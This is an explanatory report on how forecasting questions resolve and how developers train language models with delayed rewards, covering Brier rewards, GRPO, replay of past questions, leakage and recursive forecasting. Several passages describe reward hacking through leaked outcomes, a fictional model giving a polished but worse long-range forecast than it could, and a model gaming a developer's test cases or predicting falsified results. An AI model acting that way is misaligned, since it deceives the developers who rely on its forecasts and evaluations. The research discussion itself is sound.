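Several sources show what share of a set of questions had resolved by a given date. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 3.29 million Polymarket markets in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament for AI systems in spring 2026. Prieto (2023) analysed forecasts about AI in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned these forecasts in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Errington and colleagues (2021) describe an eight-year project to repeat experiments from influential cancer papers in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tracked the 100 open mathematics problems mentioned most often in papers.

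| Questions | Resolved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket markets, by September 2026 | 93.5% | Jia and colleagues |
| Metaculus AI tournament, spring 2026 | 91% | Metaculus |
| Accelerated cancer approvals, by August 2024 | 80% | *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* |
| Forecasts about AI from 2019, by June 2023 | 62% | Prieto |
| Cancer experiments chosen for replication, by 2021 | 26% | Errington and colleagues |
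| Most-discussed open maths problems, six months of 2026 | 32% | djbinder |

Each row measures resolution after a different length of time, so the table doesn't rank the fields by how often their questions eventually resolve. Of the 38,710 Polymarket markets that people had traded but that had no final result, 60% weren't due to end until after the cutoff. In an earlier snapshot, from November 2025, Nechepurenko found 16% of questions still open, but warns against calling this a non-resolution rate.

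Prediction markets also resolve a high share of their questions because they word them with deadlines. "Will X happen by June?" resolves No at the end of June even if X happens in July. On Polymarket, 74% of settled yes-or-no markets resolved No. With a deadline, a question that might otherwise stay open forever will almost certainly resolve, but the answer covers only the period up to the deadline.

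Disputes on Polymarket are rare. Nechepurenko's data to November 2025 give a rate of 1.0%, while Jia and colleagues count 4,334 disputes for 2.12 million proposed answers, or 0.2%. The fall probably reflects the growing number of routine markets on sports and cryptocurrency prices, where there is little to dispute.

Annulments are more common on Metaculus, which voided 30 of its 327 tournament questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8% in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had AI agents write 1,499 new questions and an expert resolve 100 of them by hand, at 13 minutes each. The expert annulled three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named sources never published the figures.

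The AI resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%, and its three main agents would have annulled none. The agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. An automated resolver can therefore give answers to close to 100% of questions partly because it answers some that have no valid answer.

Scientific findings, by contrast, have no deadline for replication, and few people are paid to replicate them. The cancer project planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed 50. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the authors. Even a completed replication may not settle whether the original finding was true. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 psychology studies.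 The original studies had reported a statistically significant effect in 97% of cases, and the replications found one in 36%. Researchers still disagreed about how many of the original findings were false.

Open problems in mathematics show that a flat curve can start rising again. The 32 problems resolved in six months of 2026 outnumber those resolved from 1992 to 2025, a rate more than 60 times the earlier average. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude models in November 2026. In 2025, a Kaplan–Meier table would have listed it as censored at 166 years, and a cure model fitted to the records then available would have put far too many problems in the group that never resolves. π depends on the methods people have for settling problems, so it can change when new methods appear.

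Not every problem moves straight from open to solved. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved, and 17 more as having a claim that is disputed or under review. A solved special case may be as useful for training as a full solution, but a yes-or-no resolution curve leaves it out.

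### Reviewers' scores and later citations

No official source decides how good a research paper is, and there is no resolution date. The closest thing to an outcome is how much other researchers later use the paper. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS in 2014, the year of the earlier two-committee experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compares reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with citations seven years later, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers don't dominate.

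The correlation between score and citations was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Some of that contrast comes from the selection itself. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores and log citations were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The 0.05 that Cortes and Lawrence found is about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers probably were worse at ranking the good papers, but by less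 than the raw figures suggest. The search also missed nearly half of the rejected papers, and if those were mostly weak papers that nobody cited, the correlation among all rejected papers would be higher than 0.22.

Reviewers also said whether a paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers their answers correlated with citations at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more readers.

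### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

When an outcome is years away, people often judge results by something they can measure now. Regulators use tumour shrinkage as a stand-in for longer life, and newspapers quote market prices as early signs of events. This works as long as the stand-in and the outcome rise and fall together.

When a cancer drug is approved early based on a stand-in for survival, later evidence often fails to show that patients live longer, or nobody finds out. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It found evidence of longer survival for 30%, no such evidence for 33%, and an unknown answer for 37%. The FDA counted the benefit as verified for 51 of the 90, so at least 24 of those had full approval based on another stand-in, without evidence that patients lived longer.

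A failed stand-in can also stay in use for a long time. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at 23 withdrawn uses that the FDA had approved on trials without a control group. On average, tumours had shrunk in 32% of patients, and withdrawal took 5.0 years. Of 67 US drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials.

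A stand-in can predict an outcome well until somebody acts on it. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors once gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate. Suppressing the irregular beats didn't remove the danger they signaled, and the drugs themselves did harm. Using a stand-in as a proxy reward to train a model carries the same risk. Past records can reveal this risk only if they include cases where somebody deliberately changed the stand-in.

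Market prices also mislead. Polymarket has reported that its prices were on the right side of 50% for 90.4% of markets a month before they resolved. But most markets resolve No, so prices can score well and still miss many of the events that happen. Fan and colleagues found that one day before the first report, prices had correctly predicted only 56% of the geopolitical events that occurred, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew in advance. A developer who used the previous day's prices as grades would have marked many correct warnings as wrong.

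Waiting for a later price may add little accuracy. For professional basketball games in 2026, Jia and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.205 for prices a day before the game and 0.200 for prices an hour before it. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Even the later prices left the question open until the game was played.

A forecaster's record on short questions can also stand in for the accuracy of their long-range forecasts, but it is weak evidence about forecasts for the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* uses 38 resolved questions from a tournament on existential risk to compare people's short-term skill with their views of long-term dangers. On three AI benchmarks, superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave probabilities of only 7% to 20% to the results that occurred, while domain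 experts gave them 21% to 44%. The superforecasters' good records didn't carry over even to these short-term questions about AI.

### Learning from slow feedback

An expert's opinion is often the only substitute for the truth. In the cost formula of Catalini and colleagues, experience can make up for a long wait, but people learn little from experience if they rarely find out how their judgements turned out.

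Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't, however confident they feel.

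The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if the feedback misleads. Fast feedback can still mislead. Hogarth retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease from one patient to the next, so the predictions kept coming true within a week or two.

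Feedback can also be missing for one of the two possible decisions. Employers see how the people they hired turned out but not how the applicants they rejected would have done, so they never learn that they rejected someone wrongly. Similarly, peer reviewers seldom learn what became of the papers they turned down, and citations to the papers they accept take years to accumulate.

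## Training on outcomes that arrive late

A developer who rewards a policy for accurate forecasts has to wait for the outcomes. The wait slows training and can also make the policy's answers outdated, because each update should use answers the policy gave after the previous update.

### One year with a short delay and a long one

Suppose a policy answers 500 forecasting questions every day for a year, and the developer updates it whenever the outcomes for a day's questions arrive. The outcomes arrive after one day in one case and after 183 days in the other.

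| | One-day delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| First update | Day 2 | Day 184 |
| Updates in the year | 364 | 182 |
| Questions graded | 182,000 | 91,000 |
| Earlier updates reflected in the last answers graded | 363 | 0 |

The long delay halves the number of grades, but its effect in the last row matters more. The policy doesn't change before day 184, so the untrained policy wrote every answer that the developer grades that year. The 182 updates therefore amount to training on one large batch in smaller parts. The first grade for an answer from an updated policy arrives on day 367, and until then the developer can't tell from outcomes whether the training is working.

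Old answers are also less useful for training. They show mistakes the policy may no longer make and miss any new ones. GRPO compares each word's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. In a typical setup, once a word in a well-graded answer has become 20% more likely, the grade no longer raises its probability.

Developers may therefore be tempted to reward a forecast for how good it looks when it is made. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's April 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a fictional model in 2032 that makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead, because its developers graded those against outcomes. They graded its longer-range forecasts by a reward model's immediate judgement. When they ask about an election three months away, the model gives a polished argument that turns out to be wrong, although it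 was capable of a better forecast.

### The Brier score as a reward

The usual reward for a forecast is the negative Brier score:

reward = −(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. An 80% forecast that a bill will pass scores −0.04 if the bill passes and −0.64 if it fails.

Reporting the true probability gets the highest average reward over many questions. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets −0.21 on average, compared with −0.25 for a forecast of 50% and −0.30 for 100%. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would be the same for forecasts of 51% and 100%.

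GRPO can undo this incentive when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only two forecasts for that event, 70% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.09 higher when the event happens and 0.51 lower when it doesn't, so on average it does worse. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher score an advantage of +1 and the lower score −1, whatever the gap between them. The 100% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training pushes the policy towards certainty.

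Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability range, compared with 7.9% without the division. But the second version sometimes drifted into gibberish or mixed Chinese and English, so the team penalized both.

Another common reward is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It also favours honest forecasts but penalises confident errors much more than the Brier reward does. A forecast of 0.1% for an event that happens gets −6.9, while the Brier reward never falls below −1. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model with each reward. The Brier score fell from 0.1861 before training to 0.1648 with the Brier reward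 and 0.1653 with the log reward. The log-trained model was slightly better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. These differences are small, and the choice between the two rewards probably matters less than the quality of the questions.

The Brier reward can also discourage guessing when the model has to supply both an answer and a confidence in it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used a version that gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer with confidence q, and −q² for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for stating no confidence. Their model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding a point for every correct answer cut this to about 4%.

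### Replaying past questions

Developers can avoid the delay by asking a language model to forecast past events that occurred after its training data ends. They pick a date after this training cutoff, show the model only news from before that date, and ask it to forecast what happened next. They can grade the forecast immediately, even if the outcome took a month to arrive.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated by software. They gave it news headlines from before each forecast date and went through the questions in date order, only once, because repeating them made the model memorise outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the same model before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model.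 Polymarket's own prices did much better, scoring 0.151.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 5,120 questions, with the log score as the reward and forecast horizons from days to several weeks. A separate model with access to later news decided the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. On 293 Metaculus questions, the trained model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell by half, from 0.217 to 0.104. It also beat a model seven times its size. The starting Brier score was poor, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Part of the gain may simply come from the model becoming less overconfident.

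*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, March 2026) describes how a stronger starting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also improved when the forecasting company Mantic trained it on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 0, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. A forecaster who always answered 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The model gained only three points when it trained without Mantic's background research and forecasting tools.

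Replay can't cover long delays, because the whole delay has to fit between the model's training cutoff and today. Replaying five-year questions in December 2026 would require a model that knows nothing after December 2021. Such a model would be much weaker than current ones, and what it learned might not carry over to them. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, suggest also using older events that a model remembers poorly, or invented alternatives to real events, but it is hard to check what a model remembers.

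### How later information leaks in

Replay works only if the model can't find out what happened. Otherwise, a high score may come from memory or a lucky search, and training will reward the model for finding the answer instead of forecasting it. This is reward hacking even if the outcome is undisputed.

Search engines can leak later information even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 past questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One search about North Korean missile tests returned a database first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. On 93 questions whose answers were revealed this way, a model had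 a Brier score of 0.108 with the leaky pages and 0.242 with clean pages, which was no better than its score without any pages.

The model's memory can also leak outcomes, since stated cutoff dates are only approximate. Even a partial memory reduces the error a lot. If a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast 40% for an event that happened, its Brier score would be 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, reduces the score to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that moving any forecast halfway to the truth removes three quarters of the error.

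Developers often look for this kind of leak by checking whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie find this check unreliable, because a model also legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff. When they tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, four still did better on the earlier events. Comparing the model with one with a different cutoff can separate the leak from this legitimate advantage, provided the second model's knowledge goes out of date in the same way.

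A question can also reveal its own answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being graded in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. This is the bias from keeping only resolved questions, and here the policy can exploit it. In the project by Chandak and colleagues, more than 40% of the questions selected from news articles contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, while training on cleaned ones improved them.

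Finally, training on one event can reveal the answer to another. A policy that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primary. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the policy then reaches each late question having just learned about the events shortly before it, which makes the question a short-range forecast even if the developer meant it to be long-range. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so the effect may be small for questions drawn from many unrelated news stories.

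Developers can close most of these gaps with care. Chandak and colleagues searched a fixed archive of news instead of the live web and used only articles published at least a month before each outcome. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps live search but adds a model that screens the results for leaks and blocks the sites that publish the outcomes.

### Storing answers until the outcome is known

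The other way round the delay is to ask about the real future, save the answers and fill in the rewards later. The outcome can't leak, because it doesn't exist yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system in April 2026 that does this every day:

1. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the high in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given day.
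2. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle. From roughly 2,000 that remain, the system picks 500 spread across different subjects.
3. At 20:00, the policy searches the web at least once for each question and gives a probability. It makes four separate attempts, and the system saves each one in full.
4. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes and gives each attempt its negative Brier reward. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1.
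5. GRPO updates the policy, which then answers the next batch.

The team trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested the original and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell. The models improved on most subjects, and also on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't trained on. On some days, a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

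The models could also see betting odds and prediction markets while they searched, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find and copy other people's forecasts. That skill is useful, but it won't help with questions nobody has bet on. Han and colleagues acknowledge the advantage and leave its effect on the policy for later work.

Many outcomes were still missing after one day. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because a website was late or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system permanently dropped these questions. At that rate, about 322 of each day's 500 questions produce a reward, or about 2,600 over eight days. For its separate daily benchmark, the team waits an extra day so that more answers come in. Training could do the same, but the answers would be older.

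Storing answers would work just as well for a six-month delay, since a saved answer costs almost nothing to keep. But the developer would still face the problem shown in the first table, with a year of grades that are all for the original policy's answers.

### Grading a forecast by the next forecast

Arun's post proposes a way to shorten the wait. The developer grades a long-range forecast against what the model forecasts a little later, and grades only the last forecast against the actual outcome.

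For an election on November 7, the model predicts on August 7 what its September 7 forecast will be. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the result. For example, its forecasts for the winning candidate might be 60%, 70% and 90%.

| Forecast | Graded against | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| August: 60% | September's 70% | −0.01 |
| September: 70% | October's 90% | −0.04 |
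| October: 90% | The result, 100% | −0.01 |

Each reward arrives within about a month. The scheme can still favour honest forecasts of the result, because a good forecaster's current probability is also their best guess at their next one. If new polls are equally likely to move September's forecast to 80% or 40%, the best forecast in August is 60%.

Temporal-difference learning, an established family of reinforcement learning methods, uses the same idea. It estimates the value V of a situation s from the value of the next situation s′:

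V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received along the way, γ is the discount on later rewards and α sets the size of the step. For the election, r is zero before the result and γ is 1. With α at 0.1, September's 70% would move August's estimate from 60% to 61%. Temporal-difference learning uses these steps to improve a model's predictions, whereas Arun mainly wants to get honest long-range forecasts from a model that already has the ability but optimizes only for rewards that arrive soon.

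Lee and colleagues had earlier suggested using a later market price, or a model's own later forecast, as the grade, even for questions without a clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. Arun's scheme is stricter because it requires a real outcome at the end. Without one, the model could earn a good grade for any forecast by repeating it.

Errors can build up along the chain. If each forecast carries over the optimism of the next one and adds two points of its own, three steps produce a bias of about six points, and a five-year chain of monthly steps could produce a much larger one. Arun expects training to correct this, because a biased forecast will often differ from the next one. But if every forecast is ten points too high, the forecasts all match, and the error shows only when the final reward arrives, which takes five years in a five-year chain.

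Later forecasts may also be poor grades for earlier ones. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that models given a series of news items often changed their forecasts in response to minor news when the reference forecasters didn't. Random swings would average out over enough questions, but they would slow learning.

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that they won't, each company speeds up so as not to fall behind, and the forecast comes true because they believed it. Any published forecast carries this risk, but training on outcomes also rewards the model for a forecast that comes true this way.

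The chain of forecasts depends on the final outcome being trustworthy. If the model expects somebody to falsify the result, it does best by predicting the falsified version, and every earlier forecast will follow. An honest but narrow measurement causes a similar problem. A model asked which method will best detect misaligned AI systems might choose the one that does best on the developer's test cases, even if it fails on real systems. Arun also notes that the model has to believe the developer will give out the later rewards.

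The post proposes recursive forecasting but reports no experiment. The argument is sound if the later forecasts are honest and the final outcome is reliable, but nobody knows yet how well a real model would follow the incentive.

### From days to years

The successful training runs used short horizons: one day in FutureWorld, days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label*, and 7 to 90 days in the comparison of scoring rules. They show that a late outcome can work as a reward, but it is much less certain whether the resulting skill extends to questions that take years to resolve.

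Some of what a model learns from questions that resolve quickly probably carries over to questions that take longer. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice also improved calibration on ordinary factual and reasoning tests, so a model that learns not to overstate its confidence may also avoid doing so on longer-range questions. Their model's forecasts for events up to 2028 also became more consistent with one another, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

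Other evidence suggests that short and long forecasts call for partly different skills. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones. GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, scored lower on short horizons (48.9) but higher on long ones (57.4). *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for models that predict physical systems step by step, solutions learned on long horizons also work on short ones, but those learned on short horizons do worse on long ones. Elections and wars don't follow fixed equations, so this result is only an analogy for forecasting them.

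Simulated worlds could provide long-term outcomes to train on without the wait, since a computer can run through many years quickly. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), forecast errors were larger for events further ahead. But models' rankings in the simulation correlated at only 0.43 with their rankings on a benchmark of real events, so practice in a simulation may not transfer well.

Success on questions that resolve in days is therefore weak evidence about questions that take years. A developer could get better evidence by training on one-week questions and testing on questions that resolve in one week, one month and six months. If the improvement has mostly disappeared by six months, there is little reason to expect any at five years. If it holds steady, improvement at five years is more likely, but predicting it still means extrapolating to ten times the longest horizon tested.

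## Combining the measures into one score

A developer choosing among thousands of tasks can't study agreement, expertise, cost and delay separately for each one. A single score would make the tasks easy to rank, but combining the measures requires a rule for weighing strength on one against weakness on another. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built such a score, the RL Feasibility Index, in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* It estimates how easily developers could set up reinforcement learning for each task that workers do across the US economy.

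### How the RL Feasibility Index works

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 894 occupations in 17,951 short statements. For each statement, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash follows a fixed procedure:

1. It decides whether the task needs a physical body. If so, the task gets a zero and the scoring ends. Of the tasks with valid scores, 43.9% fail at this gate.
2. It describes what the task produces and predicts which of eight dimensions will turn out to be the weakest.
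3. It writes a short justification for each dimension and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning.

A program then averages the eight scores and rescales them to run from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (mean of the eight scores − 1) / 9

The last column shows the average score among tasks that pass the gate.

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Average |
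|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rare experts disagree, with no output to inspect | A program can check the answer | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is in people's heads | All information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 4.4 |
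| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions, each depending on the last | A single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | Immediate and about each step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complicated proprietary software with no scripting | Text, code or a machine interface | 6.6 |
| Output | Nothing tangible | A self-contained product | 6.6 |

Gemini also receives the occupation as input, because the same words can describe very different work. For a statistical assistant, "prepare reports" mostly means formatting tables of numbers, but a chief sustainability officer preparing reports has to weigh qualitative evidence and other people's views.

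An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance. Data entry keyers score highest (76.1), followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero because all their tasks fail the gate.

### Whether strengths can offset a weakness

Suppose a task scores 1 on verification and 9 on the other seven dimensions. Its mean is 8 and its index is 77.8, which is higher than the average for any occupation, even though nobody can reliably grade an attempt at it.

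That example is slightly unfair, because the rubric's lowest verification score implies there is no output to inspect, so a task with that score couldn't also score 9 on output. A more realistic task would score 1 on verification, feedback and output, and 9 on the other five. Its index would still be 55.6, above the 52.0 average for tasks that pass the gate.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task someone can verify but not simulate is no better for training than one they can simulate but not verify. That is a good reason to treat the two dimensions alike, but it also suggests that a task needs both, and an average lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. They call simulability a "prerequisite" and say training is impractical without it, yet a score of 1 for simulability lowers a task's average no more than a score of 1 for tool access.

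*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an earlier index of suitability for machine learning that weighted 23 factors equally. In a simple average of 23 factors, dropping from the best score to the worst on one factor lowers the result by only about 4% of the scale. Adding more factors makes any single obstacle even harder to detect in the result.

Two alternatives are to take the lowest score or to multiply the scores. In the table, each dimension is rescaled to 0–100 before the scores are combined. The last column shows the geometric mean, which is the eighth root of the product, so that the result stays on the same scale.

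| Scores on the eight dimensions | Mean | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on all | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| 9 on seven, 1 on verification | 77.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 on seven, 2 on verification | 79.2 | 11.1 | 68.5 |
| 9 on seven, 3 on verification | 80.6 | 22.2 | 74.7 |
| 3 on all | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

With the mean, a point gained on any dimension makes up for a point lost on any other, however low the other already is. The minimum counts only the weakest dimension, so a task with one weakness scores the same as a task that is equally weak everywhere. The product allows some trade-off, since doubling one rescaled score offsets halving another, but a zero on any dimension makes the combined score zero.

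The geometric mean and the minimum are both sensitive to scoring errors. Raising the verification score from 1 to 2 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 68.5, and a language model could easily be one point off. The minimum tends to come from a dimension the scorer underrated. If all eight true scores are 6 and each estimate is equally likely to be 5, 6 or 7, the lowest estimate will be 5 in 96% of cases.

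None of the three rules fits training perfectly. Pooling several cheap checks can offset noisy grading, unless the graders share the same errors. But a perfect simulator doesn't help if nobody can tell which attempts succeeded. Catalini and colleagues use a rule close to a minimum to model which work AI will take over. A machine must be able to do the task cheaply and a person must be able to verify the result at an affordable cost, so cheaper automation can't make up for unaffordable verification.

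It seems best to set a pass mark for each requirement that training can't do without and average the rest. The index already applies a pass mark to physical work and could do the same for verification and simulability. Tomei and Klein Teeselink use Gemini's prediction of the weakest dimension only to check Gemini's reasoning, but they could also report it beside the score.

The choice of rule matters more if many tasks have such uneven scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that captures the most variation between tasks. Here this first component accounts for 69.0% of the variation, and all eight dimensions contribute to it in the same direction. Tasks that score well on one dimension therefore usually score well on the others, so averaging the scores loses little information for a typical task. The exception is tool access, which varies largely independently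 of the other dimensions.

The 69% calls for caution, though. Gemini gives all eight scores in a single response, so one overall judgment of a task may make the scores more alike. The analysis also shows only which combinations of scores are common, not whether a good simulator makes up for a poor verifier during model training.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if different scorers, or the same scorer on another day, give the same result. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. The most useful evidence of validity is that the score predicts something.

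Tomei and Klein Teeselink tested reliability by having two more language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, score the same tasks. Correlations between pairs of models were 0.87 to 0.90 for tasks and about 0.97 for occupations. These correlations suggest that the rankings are reliable, but they don't reflect differences in the level of the scores. GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average of 59.6, compared with about 52 from the other two models.

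Much of the agreement also comes from the gate. The gap between tasks scored zero and the average digital task accounts for about 80% of the variance in Gemini's task scores. If two models passed the same tasks and then scored them at random around the same average, their scores would still correlate at about 0.80. The models agreed on the gate for only 94% to 95% of tasks, so they must also agree somewhat on how to score digital tasks, but less than a correlation of 0.90 suggests.

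The gate has an even larger effect on the index's correlation with an earlier measure of exposure to AI. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and gave half credit if it would need additional software. Their measure correlates with the index at 0.91 across all occupations, but at only 0.38 among tasks that pass the gate. When the labels come from people instead of GPT-4, the correlation drops from 0.85 to −0.10.

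The two measures therefore mostly agree that manual work such as washing dishes should score low, but they rank digital work quite differently. Writers and physicists score high on exposure, because a language model can save them time, but low on feasibility, because their output is hard to verify or their work is hard to simulate. This difference may well be correct, since the measures are meant to capture different things, but the correlation can't show whether either one captures what it is meant to.

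The zeros also explain why mental health counsellors score slightly above the median occupation, even though the rubric gives the outcome of psychotherapy as an example of something professionals dispute. The median is only 28.9 because many occupations include a lot of physical work, and it rises to 56.4 when physical tasks are left out.

Comparing a model's scores with people's is a tougher test than comparing them with another model's. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) compares a model's scores with people's for a related measure. A language model rated 19,265 O\*NET statements on how much each involves producing something, such as drafting a report, rather than judging it, as an auditor does. Four people then scored a random sample of 200 statements without seeing the model's scores or one another's.

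The four people's scores correlated at only 0.52 on average, and two people typically differed by 24 points out of 100. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of all four, close to the maximum of 0.89 that the reliability of that average allows. The model also predicted the average of any three people better than the fourth person did. By contrast, when two language models scored 500 statements under differently worded instructions, their scores correlated at 0.99. Agreement between models can therefore greatly overstate how much people agree about a concept.

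Even so, Gan's score adds little to predictions of employment. O\*NET already rates how much judging each occupation involves, and adding Gan's score to a model based on those ratings explained only another 0.6 percentage points of the variation in employment growth between 2019 and 2025. White-collar occupations that involve more producing have grown more slowly since 2012, with no change in the trend after 2022, so the pattern began well before generative AI could have caused it.

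Nobody has yet compared the RL Feasibility Index with observed automation, which Tomei and Klein Teeselink name as a next step. That comparison would test the index only indirectly, because companies also consider wages, legal limits and the cost of building a training environment when deciding what to automate. The scoring instructions also count methods that may take up to five years to arrive, so a low rate of automation today wouldn't refute a high score. A more direct test would be to train one model on a sample of tasks with high, middling and low scores, and measure its improvement with a trusted grader not used in training. The same experiment could show whether the mean, the minimum or the product best predicts improvement.

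### Verifiability changes with the attempts

Whether a checker can separate good attempts from bad ones depends on the attempts as well as the task, but all of these scores are assigned to a description of the task, as if its verifiability were fixed.

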